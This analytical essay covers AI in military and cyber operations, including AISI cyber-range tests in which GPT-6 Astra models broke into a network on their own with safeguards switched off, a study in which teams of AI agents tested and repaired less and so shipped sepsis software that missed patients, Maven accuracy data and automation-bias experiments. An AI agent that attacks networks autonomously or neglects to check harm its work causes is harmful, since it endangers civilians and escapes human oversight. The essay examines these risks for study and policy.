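Delay is often more dangerous in defence than in offence. An attacking force can usually postpone an operation by a day to check its map, at the risk of losing an opportunity, but a defender faces an intruder who is already moving. If that intruder were as fast as the models in Booz Allen's laboratory, an analyst who spent ten minutes reading the first alert would have about six minutes left.

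Many defensive actions are also easy to undo. If software wrongly disconnects an officer's laptop, somebody can reconnect it, and the officer loses a few minutes of work. It makes sense to let software take such steps immediately and have a person review them afterwards. Futurescot, a Scottish technology publication, reports that the NCSC envisages defensive agents that detect and contain breaches at machine speed.

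The NCSC does not think those agents are ready, however. Dave Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, argues that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", Martin reports. Defenders work on live systems, so a bad software fix or firewall rule can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. They also lack a clear sign of success, because a quiet network may be safe or may contain an unnoticed intruder, whereas an attacker's tool either gets in or doesn't. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

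His warning is hard to reconcile with an intruder who needs 16 minutes, unless defenders sort their actions in advance. The NCSC offers five tests for sorting them: an action's reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. Disconnecting one laptop would usually pass all five, while disconnecting a hospital's network would fail at least three, even though the technical command might be almost identical. Software could have standing permission to disconnect the laptop but need a doctor's or manager's agreement to disconnect the network.

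Chismon's contrast also depends on the kind of attacker. A criminal who breaks into a network has succeeded once he collects a ransom, but a military force that obeys the law must also know how its attack affected civilians. A signal from its malware shows only that the malware is running. Such a force therefore has the same trouble measuring success as the defender, and it usually can't repair the damage if it was wrong. That is an argument for slower offensive operations, with more approval before and during them, even where the technology allows faster ones.

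### What AI agents could do by December 2026

The most useful public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. Its earlier range, The Last Ones, represented a small, weakly defended company. An attack required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

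AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it without human help:

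| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

The test had limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public using the released versions could not expect the same results, though an armed force might well obtain a version without safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. All the runs also used the same network. Even on that network, a model that succeeded 80 percent of the time would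 have about a 7 percent chance of winning twelve times out of twelve.

Results were less uniform in other tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in challenges on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "Elite". The three nonzero rates were still roughly two to four times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. By late 2026, then, the best agents could break into some well-defended networks without help, but nobody could count on them to break into a particular one.

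For oversight, the times and costs may matter more than the success rates. Fifteen hours is long enough for a person to stop an operation at a few important points, such as before the agent enters a new part of the network, so "machine speed" is a poor reason to omit those checks. But at the median price, a hundred such operations would cost about $17,000 in model use, so a force could easily start more than its officers could follow.

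The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. Planners cannot list in advance every method such an agent might use, so they would do better to limit where it may go and what it may change there. AISI tested whether the models could get into the network but not whether they could leave part of it alone, so its results do not show whether an agent would respect such limits.

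### Why teams of agents check less

A large operation may involve several agents. One could map the network, another choose the machines to disrupt and a third carry out the disruption. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that larger teams of agents often catch fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

In one of their experiments, AI agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No solution could meet both, so the agents had to choose between saving more patients and staying within the cost limit. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, so catching 95 percent meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other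 73 at $500 each would bring the average to $1,445.

Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

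Greater capability did not reliably widen the gap. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender and had to trade popularity against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. An operator therefore can't assume that a result from testing one agent, or even one team on one task, will hold elsewhere.

The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in the sepsis teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Across the five models, single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for whether any agent had tested the software, found harm and attempted a repair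 reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence but not proof, since the researchers did not assign those behaviours at random. They also identified the behaviours using another Claude model, which had access to each run's outcome. The explanation fit the recommender experiment less well.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not consistently help either. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall.

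In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document stating what the whole system had to do to be safe, and one programmer became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The two measures seem to work differently. The lead made the team test and repair more, while the document on its own hardly affected testing but apparently made the agents more cautious in their own parts. Together, the measures brought the sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent, and they came close to doing so in the recommender task with every model but one. Catching more patients also meant spending more.

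The study covered only Claude models writing medical software, which differs greatly from attacking a network, but its result still bears directly on limits set before launch. A written order to leave the hospital alone may make each agent more careful without making any of them check whether the operation as a whole is harming it. One agent should have that job and the power to halt the others. It should probably run on a different model, since a lead agent running on the same model may miss the same things as the rest of the team, although Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this. A person can then watch one agent instead of nine, but remains responsible for what all of them do.

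### Which legal problems are new?

Pouw and Pijpers presented their analysis at the 2025 International Conference on Cyber Conflict (CyCon) in Tallinn. They warn that people are quick to blame AI for legal difficulties that have other causes, and they sort the difficulties into three layers.

The first layer is the law itself, which has used vague terms such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions since long before AI. Pouw and Pijpers regard this vagueness as a strength, because abstract rules can cover weapons the drafters never imagined.

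The strictest rules in the law of war apply only to an "attack", which the law defines as an act of violence. Lawyers usually take this to mean something likely to injure people or damage objects. For cyber operations, they have long disagreed about whether a computer that merely stops working is damaged, and whether data count as an object. The NotPetya malware, which did not use AI, raised both questions.

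AI adds the third layer of problems. People may be unable to see how a system reached its output, and a system that adapts may behave differently after its legal review. These problems are newer, and they affect drones and targeting software as well as cyber operations.

Pouw and Pijpers imagine two states that use the same AI-driven malware against a common enemy. The malware finds, adapts to and exploits targets without human intervention. It disables military systems, and the effects spread to civilian systems with severe consequences. State A considers this an attack, so it must verify the targets, weigh the expected civilian harm and take precautions. State B considers it an ordinary military operation and accepts only a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians. This disagreement is old, but AI could make State B's reading more attractive because it lets a state do more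 harm while staying just below the threshold of an attack.

The Lieber Institute article tentatively attributes what is unique about AI in offensive cyber operations mostly to the way the three layers combine. One part of that combination does look new. The law places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan and decide upon an attack". Pouw and Pijpers observe that people generally stay involved in planning, but that their oversight weakens during target selection, the attack itself and monitoring. If malware chooses its targets after launch, the people who approved the operation may never have heard of the machines it disables.

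NotPetya's planners can't have known every computer it would reach, but its behaviour was fixed, so a legal adviser could have learned before launch what it would do to any machine it infected. When an agent builds its own tools during an operation, the adviser has no finished weapon to review before launch.

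## How reliable and predictable are the machines?

A review before launch is useful only if the machine later behaves much as it did during the review, and a high test score does not guarantee that. Suppose two programs each label 90 percent of vehicles correctly, but one makes nearly all its mistakes in fog, while the other's mistakes follow no known pattern. A commander can switch off the first program in fog, but can guard against the second's mistakes only by checking everything it does.

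Predictability also depends on what users know. Interviewed in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson described a 2001 US strike in Afghanistan in which the device holding the target's coordinates ran out of battery. When it came back on, it had replaced them with its own position, and the missile hit US forces. The device may have worked as its makers intended, but its users did not know about the reset.

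In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes another machine that surprised its users. During a test, a boat was towing an autonomous vessel out to sea when the vessel accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and put the towing boat's captain in the water.

### How accurate is Maven?

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the software's rate fell below 30 percent. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* gives the same figures as rates for recognising a tank, with the drop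 occurring in snow. This narrower description is more plausible, since a single rate is unlikely to cover every kind of object. Neither article gives the analysts' rate in snow, so they don't show whether the gap widened there.

These figures are now old, and reviews of Manson's book have since reported others. *Point, click, destroy* (2026) reports that models that succeeded 70 percent of the time in Afghanistan did so 30 percent of the time in the Philippines. Long after Maven was deployed in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. Kraus adds that more than half of its detections were wrong in its early days in Somalia. These numbers do not show a trend, because they measure different things and the reviews do not date most of them precisely.

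Officials have been more forthcoming about speed. Frank Whitworth, who then led the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs much of Maven, told Defense One (2025) that the delay between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 percent. He gave part of the credit to work on the models' accuracy and efficiency, but the published remarks include no accuracy figure. An official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* called processing speed the best measure of how well the programme was doing that year. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, and Maven may well have improved with it, but the shorter delay applies to false detections as well as correct ones.

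A machine that is less accurate on average than the people it works with can still help them. Before one US drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the Maven team ran the same video through the software, it detected him in less than a second. If people recognise 84 percent of tanks, software recognises 60 percent, and their mistakes are unrelated, then at least one of them will recognise about 94 percent of the tanks. A human-machine team gets that benefit only if somebody can tell which is right when they disagree.

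### Why most flagged buildings may be civilian

An accuracy figure can also mislead because it leaves out how rare the targets are. Suppose a town has 10,000 buildings, of which 100 are military. A detector finds 90 percent of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags 90 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, so only about 15 percent of the flagged buildings are military.

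The detector has given the right answer for 9,495 of the 10,000 buildings, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as 95 percent accurate. (A detector that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate.) What the approving officer needs to know is the chance that a flagged building is military, which is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of buildings that are military, *d* is the share of military buildings that the detector finds, and *f* is the share of civilian buildings that it wrongly flags. When *p* is small, *f* matters much more than *d*. A detector that found all 100 military buildings would raise the 15 percent only to 17 percent. To make nine flags in ten correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent.

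At Maven's rate of ten false detections per square kilometre, a search of an area ten kilometres by ten would produce about 1,000 false detections. If the area held 50 enemy vehicles and the software found every one, fewer than 5 percent of its detections would be correct.

Planners can make a larger share of the flags correct by using the detector where military buildings are common. On a base with 1,000 buildings, half of them military, the same detector would flag 450 military buildings and 25 civilian ones, so about 95 percent of its flags would be right. Manson heard a similar argument about war at sea. If civilian ships have had time to leave an area, almost anything still there is hostile, and a weapon that misses will probably hit water. This works only if the civilians have left, and it is no use in a city.

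A second check also helps. If another sensor with the same error rates examined the 585 flagged buildings, it would confirm 81 of the military ones and about 25 of the civilian ones, raising the share of correct flags to 77 percent. This figure assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. A long, low school that looks like a barracks from a satellite will probably look like one from a drone too.

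### Why performance falls in combat

In war, unlike in the town example, a detector's error rates vary with where it looks. The most obvious reason is that the battlefield differs from the training data. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the model also learns the backgrounds in those images. In Afghanistan people stood out against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines they walked in front of thick green jungle. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Sea spray on the lens of a small boat's camera could make the software lose track of a ship.

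Sometimes the data needed to train an algorithm hardly exist. When the Maven team wanted to build an algorithm for finding submarines, it learned that the Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft wiped their hard drives after every mission. The team had to persuade the Navy to keep the recordings, and added hundreds of thousands of items from ships, buoys and port cameras.

A model may also report high confidence in conditions it handles poorly. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. "It was confidently wrong," said Daniel Simpson, then a major general in Air Force intelligence, who blamed the training data. Accepting only high-confidence detections would have given little protection, because the confidence score was wrong too.

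Wrong or outdated inputs cause a different kind of failure, because software can process them correctly and still produce a bad result. Outdated intelligence appears to have led to the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, and a better ranking algorithm would not have updated that intelligence. Tests can easily miss this problem if the testers supply clean, current data.

The enemy also has good reason to make the software fail. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because all of them are camouflaged. He thinks it works better in large offensives against targets in the open. His company builds such systems, so he has no obvious motive to understate what they can do.

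Deception is harder to allow for than weather. Snowfall does not depend on the algorithm's weaknesses, so engineers can estimate how often it will occur and how much it will impair the software. But an enemy who discovers that a certain net or a parked bus defeats the software will use it everywhere, so a weakness that affected 2 percent of the test images could affect most of the real targets.

### What the Air Force found in its DASH trials

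Proposing a plan is a different task from recognising a tank. Some of the most detailed public evidence on it comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these trials, companies and a team of military programmers write software for one kind of decision and try it in simulated battles in Las Vegas. The users are mostly air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The Air Force held three trials in 2025:

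| Trial | Task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Teams with software decided seven times as fast | Software's errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 2, July | Choose a weapon for a target | Software under 10 seconds, people about 16 minutes | Software's errors on a par with people's |
| DASH 3, September | Draw up courses of action | Software under a minute, people about 19 minutes | 97 percent of plans viable for the best system, 48 percent for people |

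*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the design of DASH 1. Four companies and one military team wrote the software. US and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without it and then a similar one with it. The problems ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Because the run without software always came first, practice may explain part of the gain in speed, and starting half the crews with the software would have shown how much.

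In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment, programmers from six companies and a military team first watched crews work unaided. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Overall, the software generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Its error rate was similar, which implies roughly 30 times as many bad options.

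One company's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. At 70 percent, a list of 300 options contains about 90 invalid ones. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager might look only at the top few. The relevant error rate would then be the rate among those few, which the officials did not report.

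Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force representative on the team that runs the trials, was more guarded than the press release. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said that some of the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, the software might pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude said the software took about eight seconds and people took 16 minutes, which makes the software about 120 times as fast. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, said it was 16 times as fast, perhaps because the two men were describing different measurements. A battle manager in the same article said the tools also produced inaccurate results and failed to recognise some messages, which suggested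 to him that the Air Force should organise its data better.

In DASH 3, six companies and a military team worked with US, Canadian and British personnel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best system's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People working without AI took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans met that standard. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning confident outputs that are false or irrelevant.

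Most of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* come from Ohlund himself. The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and limited their time. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing documents, about 20 pages long, but the company behind the best system had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative text for its software. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of real data. Experienced planners would therefore probably score higher than 48 percent on familiar problems, and the software's 97 percent required preparation that a staff in combat might not have time for.

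The simulation also could not fully represent weather, so human operators added effects such as airfield closures by hand. Claude had cited cloud as an example of what the software overlooked two months earlier, and DASH 3 did not thoroughly test whether anybody had fixed that.

Choosing the best system also overstates how well the machines perform, and Henley gives no average for the other tools. If seven tools each produced good plans 80 percent of the time and each was scored on 20 plans, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would score 95 percent or better by luck alone. Luck would matter much less with hundreds of plans per tool, but Henley does not say how many there were. She also does not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. Judges who knew might have been too generous or too harsh.

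More important for human-machine teams, most of the quality figures describe the software alone. In DASH 1, the seven-fold gain was for people and software together, but the error comparison was for the software only. In DASH 3, the 97 percent refers to machine-generated recommendations. There is no figure for the share of good plans after people had reviewed, changed or rejected the machine's proposals. It could be higher than 97 percent, or lower if hurried people spoiled good plans. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which suggests that a viable plan could still need work.

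Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If software performed each step correctly 97 percent of the time, and errors at different steps were independent, all 13 would be correct only 67 percent of the time. People could raise that figure by checking the work between steps, but the checks would take up some of the time saved. Ohlund said that none of the tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use.

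The Air Force has since begun to link the steps. In May 2026 it ran a trial in which three tools from different companies identified objects, matched weapons to them and generated plans. One battle manager said his team completed five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. Ohlund gave no accuracy figures in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, and was still waiting for the full analysis. Another DASH trial followed in July. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes software that showed developers and crews measurements of their performance in real time, but reports no results for speed or validity. Ohlund said the trials were moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to those of war, but they make a score like 97 percent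 harder to define.

### Asking a language model twice

The absence of hallucinations in DASH 3 is encouraging, but a single run cannot show whether a language model answers consistently. These models choose each word from a range of likely ones, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The wording and setting of the question also affect the answer.

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how predictably AI models behave. In the most recent study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply in games with a deadline. Testers who had run only the open-ended games would have concluded that the model was cautious.

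In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked five models what to do in the same crisis, let them answer in their own words, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. All five were inconsistent, and some of their recommendations had almost nothing in common. Turning off the randomness in the models' output did not solve the problem. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than randomness did.

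*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts. The models and experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions. A model's choices also depended on whether it decided for a team directly or first wrote out an imaginary discussion among the team's members. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), models ran eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts, in ways that were hard to predict.

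Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the results are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging how today's models behave. None of the simulations closely resembles work on a targeting platform. People are inconsistent too, and two groups of officers given the same crisis would be unlikely to write the same plan.

How much inconsistency matters depends on the job. An officer who wants ten ideas for attacking a radar benefits from variety. But Livingstone reports that Claude also drafted legal justifications for strikes while it was used on Maven, and a justification should not depend on how somebody phrased the request. Manson notes that models tend to agree with the person asking, so an officer who asks why a strike is lawful may get a different answer from one who asks whether it is. A model can be made to check its answer before giving it, but if it misread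 the file the first time, it could easily misread it again.

### What testing can establish

A good test before fielding can show how often a system is right on a given kind of case. If a system makes no mistakes in 300 representative trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 1 percent. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, and at that pace even a 1 percent error rate would mean about ten mistakes a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

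Testing can also make a system more predictable if testers look for the conditions in which it fails instead of only measuring its average performance. They can report results separately for snow, smoke and damaged vehicles, put the same question to a language model many times and in different words, and pay a team to design camouflage and decoys. They should also check the confidence scores. About nine in ten of the detections that the software rates at 90 percent should be right, and the Air Force tool of 2021 would have failed that check badly.

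No test can represent conditions that nobody thought of. In early 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, its snow or the tanks there. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training data. After that, the software began to detect objects. Over 2021 and 2022, the team narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

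Retraining overnight is hard to combine with careful approval. In 2026 NGA invited companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Ninety days may be reasonable for a new product, but an army that waited that long for each update would be using software trained for the previous season. Skipping the process would mean using unaccredited software, which is risky because retraining a model to recognise tanks in snow can make it worse at something else. A sensible compromise would be for engineers to run each new version through a fixed set of test cases that takes a few hours and includes every serious past mistake. The replacement of Claude on Maven is a larger change than an update and would call for testing the new model from the beginning.

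Earlier results may no longer hold even if the software stays the same, because a model becomes less accurate as conditions diverge from its training data, for example when winter arrives or the enemy starts welding metal cages onto its tanks. Manson describes "algorithmic drift" as a tendency of algorithms to become less accurate with use, but use itself does not degrade a fixed model. An armed force can detect the loss of accuracy only if it keeps checking a sample of the machine's outputs against what was there. The sample has to include places where the machine found nothing, or the checks will never reveal the targets it missed.

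Almost none of this is public. Manson points out that the Pentagon requires testing as it pushes to adopt AI, but that the public lacks concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where commanders have decided not to rely on one. Commanders have good reasons to hide Maven's weaknesses from an enemy, but the officers who use the software need a dated list of them.

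## Do people in these teams trust the machine too much or too little?

An officer with such a list would know when to doubt the machine, but she might still follow it in snow or overrule it on a clear day. When a machine gives advice, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Person follows the advice | Person overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is right | Good advice used | Good advice wasted |
| Machine is wrong | Error let through | Error caught |

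Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's errors, while algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice even when that advice is better than one's own judgement. Calibrated reliance means following the machine when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Nobody manages this perfectly, because people rarely know at the time whether the machine is right.

On a yes-or-no question, advice matters only when the machine and the person disagree, and then exactly one of them is right. Let *q* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. Let *a* be how often the person follows it in those cases, and *b* how often she follows it when it is wrong. The advice then changes her accuracy on the disputed questions by

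*qa* − (1 − *q*)*b*

An officer's behaviour alone can't show whether she trusts the machine too much. Suppose that when they disagree, she follows the machine in 90 percent of the cases where it is right and 30 percent of those where it is wrong. If the machine is right in 80 percent of disagreements, her accuracy on them is 66 percentage points higher than if she had always kept her own answer. If it is right in only 20 percent, the same behaviour lowers her accuracy by 6 points.

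### Does knowing about AI make people more careful?

In the largest military experiment on this question, described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn varied these conditions at random, including whether the advice was right.

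The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to be overconfident in it, and people who knew a lot to be more balanced. The middle group's overconfidence would be an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding. The results fit this pattern. After advice from the AI, participants with the least background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with more background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most.

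These percentages look small because they include rounds in which the adviser agreed with the participant. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so a rate of 25 percent means that participants deferred to the adviser in roughly half of the disagreements.

The falling part of the curve depends on relatively few people. Three quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a background scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The peak is near the average score of 0.23 in the raw data, but at about 0.42 according to the coefficients of the statistical model, which allows only one smooth bend. Horowitz and Kahn's data support the general shape, but they don't show how much people need to know before their reliance starts to fall.

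The curve also counts changes from wrong to right, which an adviser is meant to produce. One analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring accuracy. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence than the curve that knowledge helps, although people who know about AI may also differ in other ways.

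Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18 percent of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. A well-tested human was the most persuasive adviser, but when the adviser was still in testing, people preferred the machine to the human.

### Are future officers different?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of the rounds with advice, compared with 23 percent for the survey group.

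The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3). The intervals do not overlap. Both estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

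The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, while the public treated the two almost alike. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible, but it could not make the cadets more accurate here because that adviser was right no more often than the other.

Kahn and colleagues regard aversion, the rejection of correct AI advice, as potentially just as harmful as automation bias. They cite a 1988 incident in which the crew of a US warship rejected a correct identification from the Aegis combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner. Their experiment found no difference in aversion between cadets, who rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, and the public, who rejected it in 45.1 percent. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to take good advice.

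That conclusion is shaky. Kahn and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. But they counted 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, and the design would produce about 1,560 and 524 easy rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant. Only about half of those should have been contradictions. The count of "rejected" advice therefore seems to include people who were already right, agreed with the AI and had no reason to change their answer. If so, it is a poor measure of aversion in either group.

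The finding on wrong advice is better supported, but the two groups differed in more than military education. The cadets scored 77 percent in practice, while the public sample scored 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit.

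### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Friend-or-foe puzzles leave out the hardest part of targeting, deciding whether an attack is worth the harm to civilians. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested that decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

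In a study described in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants decided whether to approve strikes, based on information from either an AI system or human intelligence officers. They were more willing to approve when the information came from humans, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

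Explanations narrowed the gap. The abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information "eliminated the gap". Neither text gives the size of the gap with or without explanations, so it is unclear how much the two accounts differ. A commenter on Schneier's post, citing the paper's figures, says the explained version listed three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

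These experiments are the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will defer to a computer, because they had a large sample of the right people and a realistic screen. But they do not show that soldiers check the machine's work well, because they compared trust in the AI with trust in human officers. Suppose participants approved 90 percent of the strikes that humans proposed and 80 percent of identical ones from the AI. That would count as aversion to the AI, even though participants approved most of its strikes. If they approved both kinds equally often without checking them, the comparison would show no bias.

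The published results also concern approvals, and there is no agreed correct answer on whether to approve a strike that would probably kill several civilians, so the participants' decisions do not fit into the two-by-two table. Their reluctance may have been appropriate caution, or it may have wasted good intelligence. For the same reason, an explanation that makes people approve more strikes has improved their decisions only if they should have approved the extra strikes.

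Strikes can increase even when officers are more reluctant to approve targets found by AI, because AI can find so many more of them. Shereshevsky imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the human-led process's targets and only 45 percent of the AI system's, approvals would still rise from 90 a year to more than 8,000.

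### People who gave way to a random robot

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference than this. In its simulation of drone warfare, participants saw eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each image marking enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried, hear a robot's opinion, answer again and decide whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

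The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. Each person completed 12 trials without learning whether their answers were right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58 percent | 67 percent |
| Changed their decision about the missile when it disagreed | 62 percent | 67 percent |
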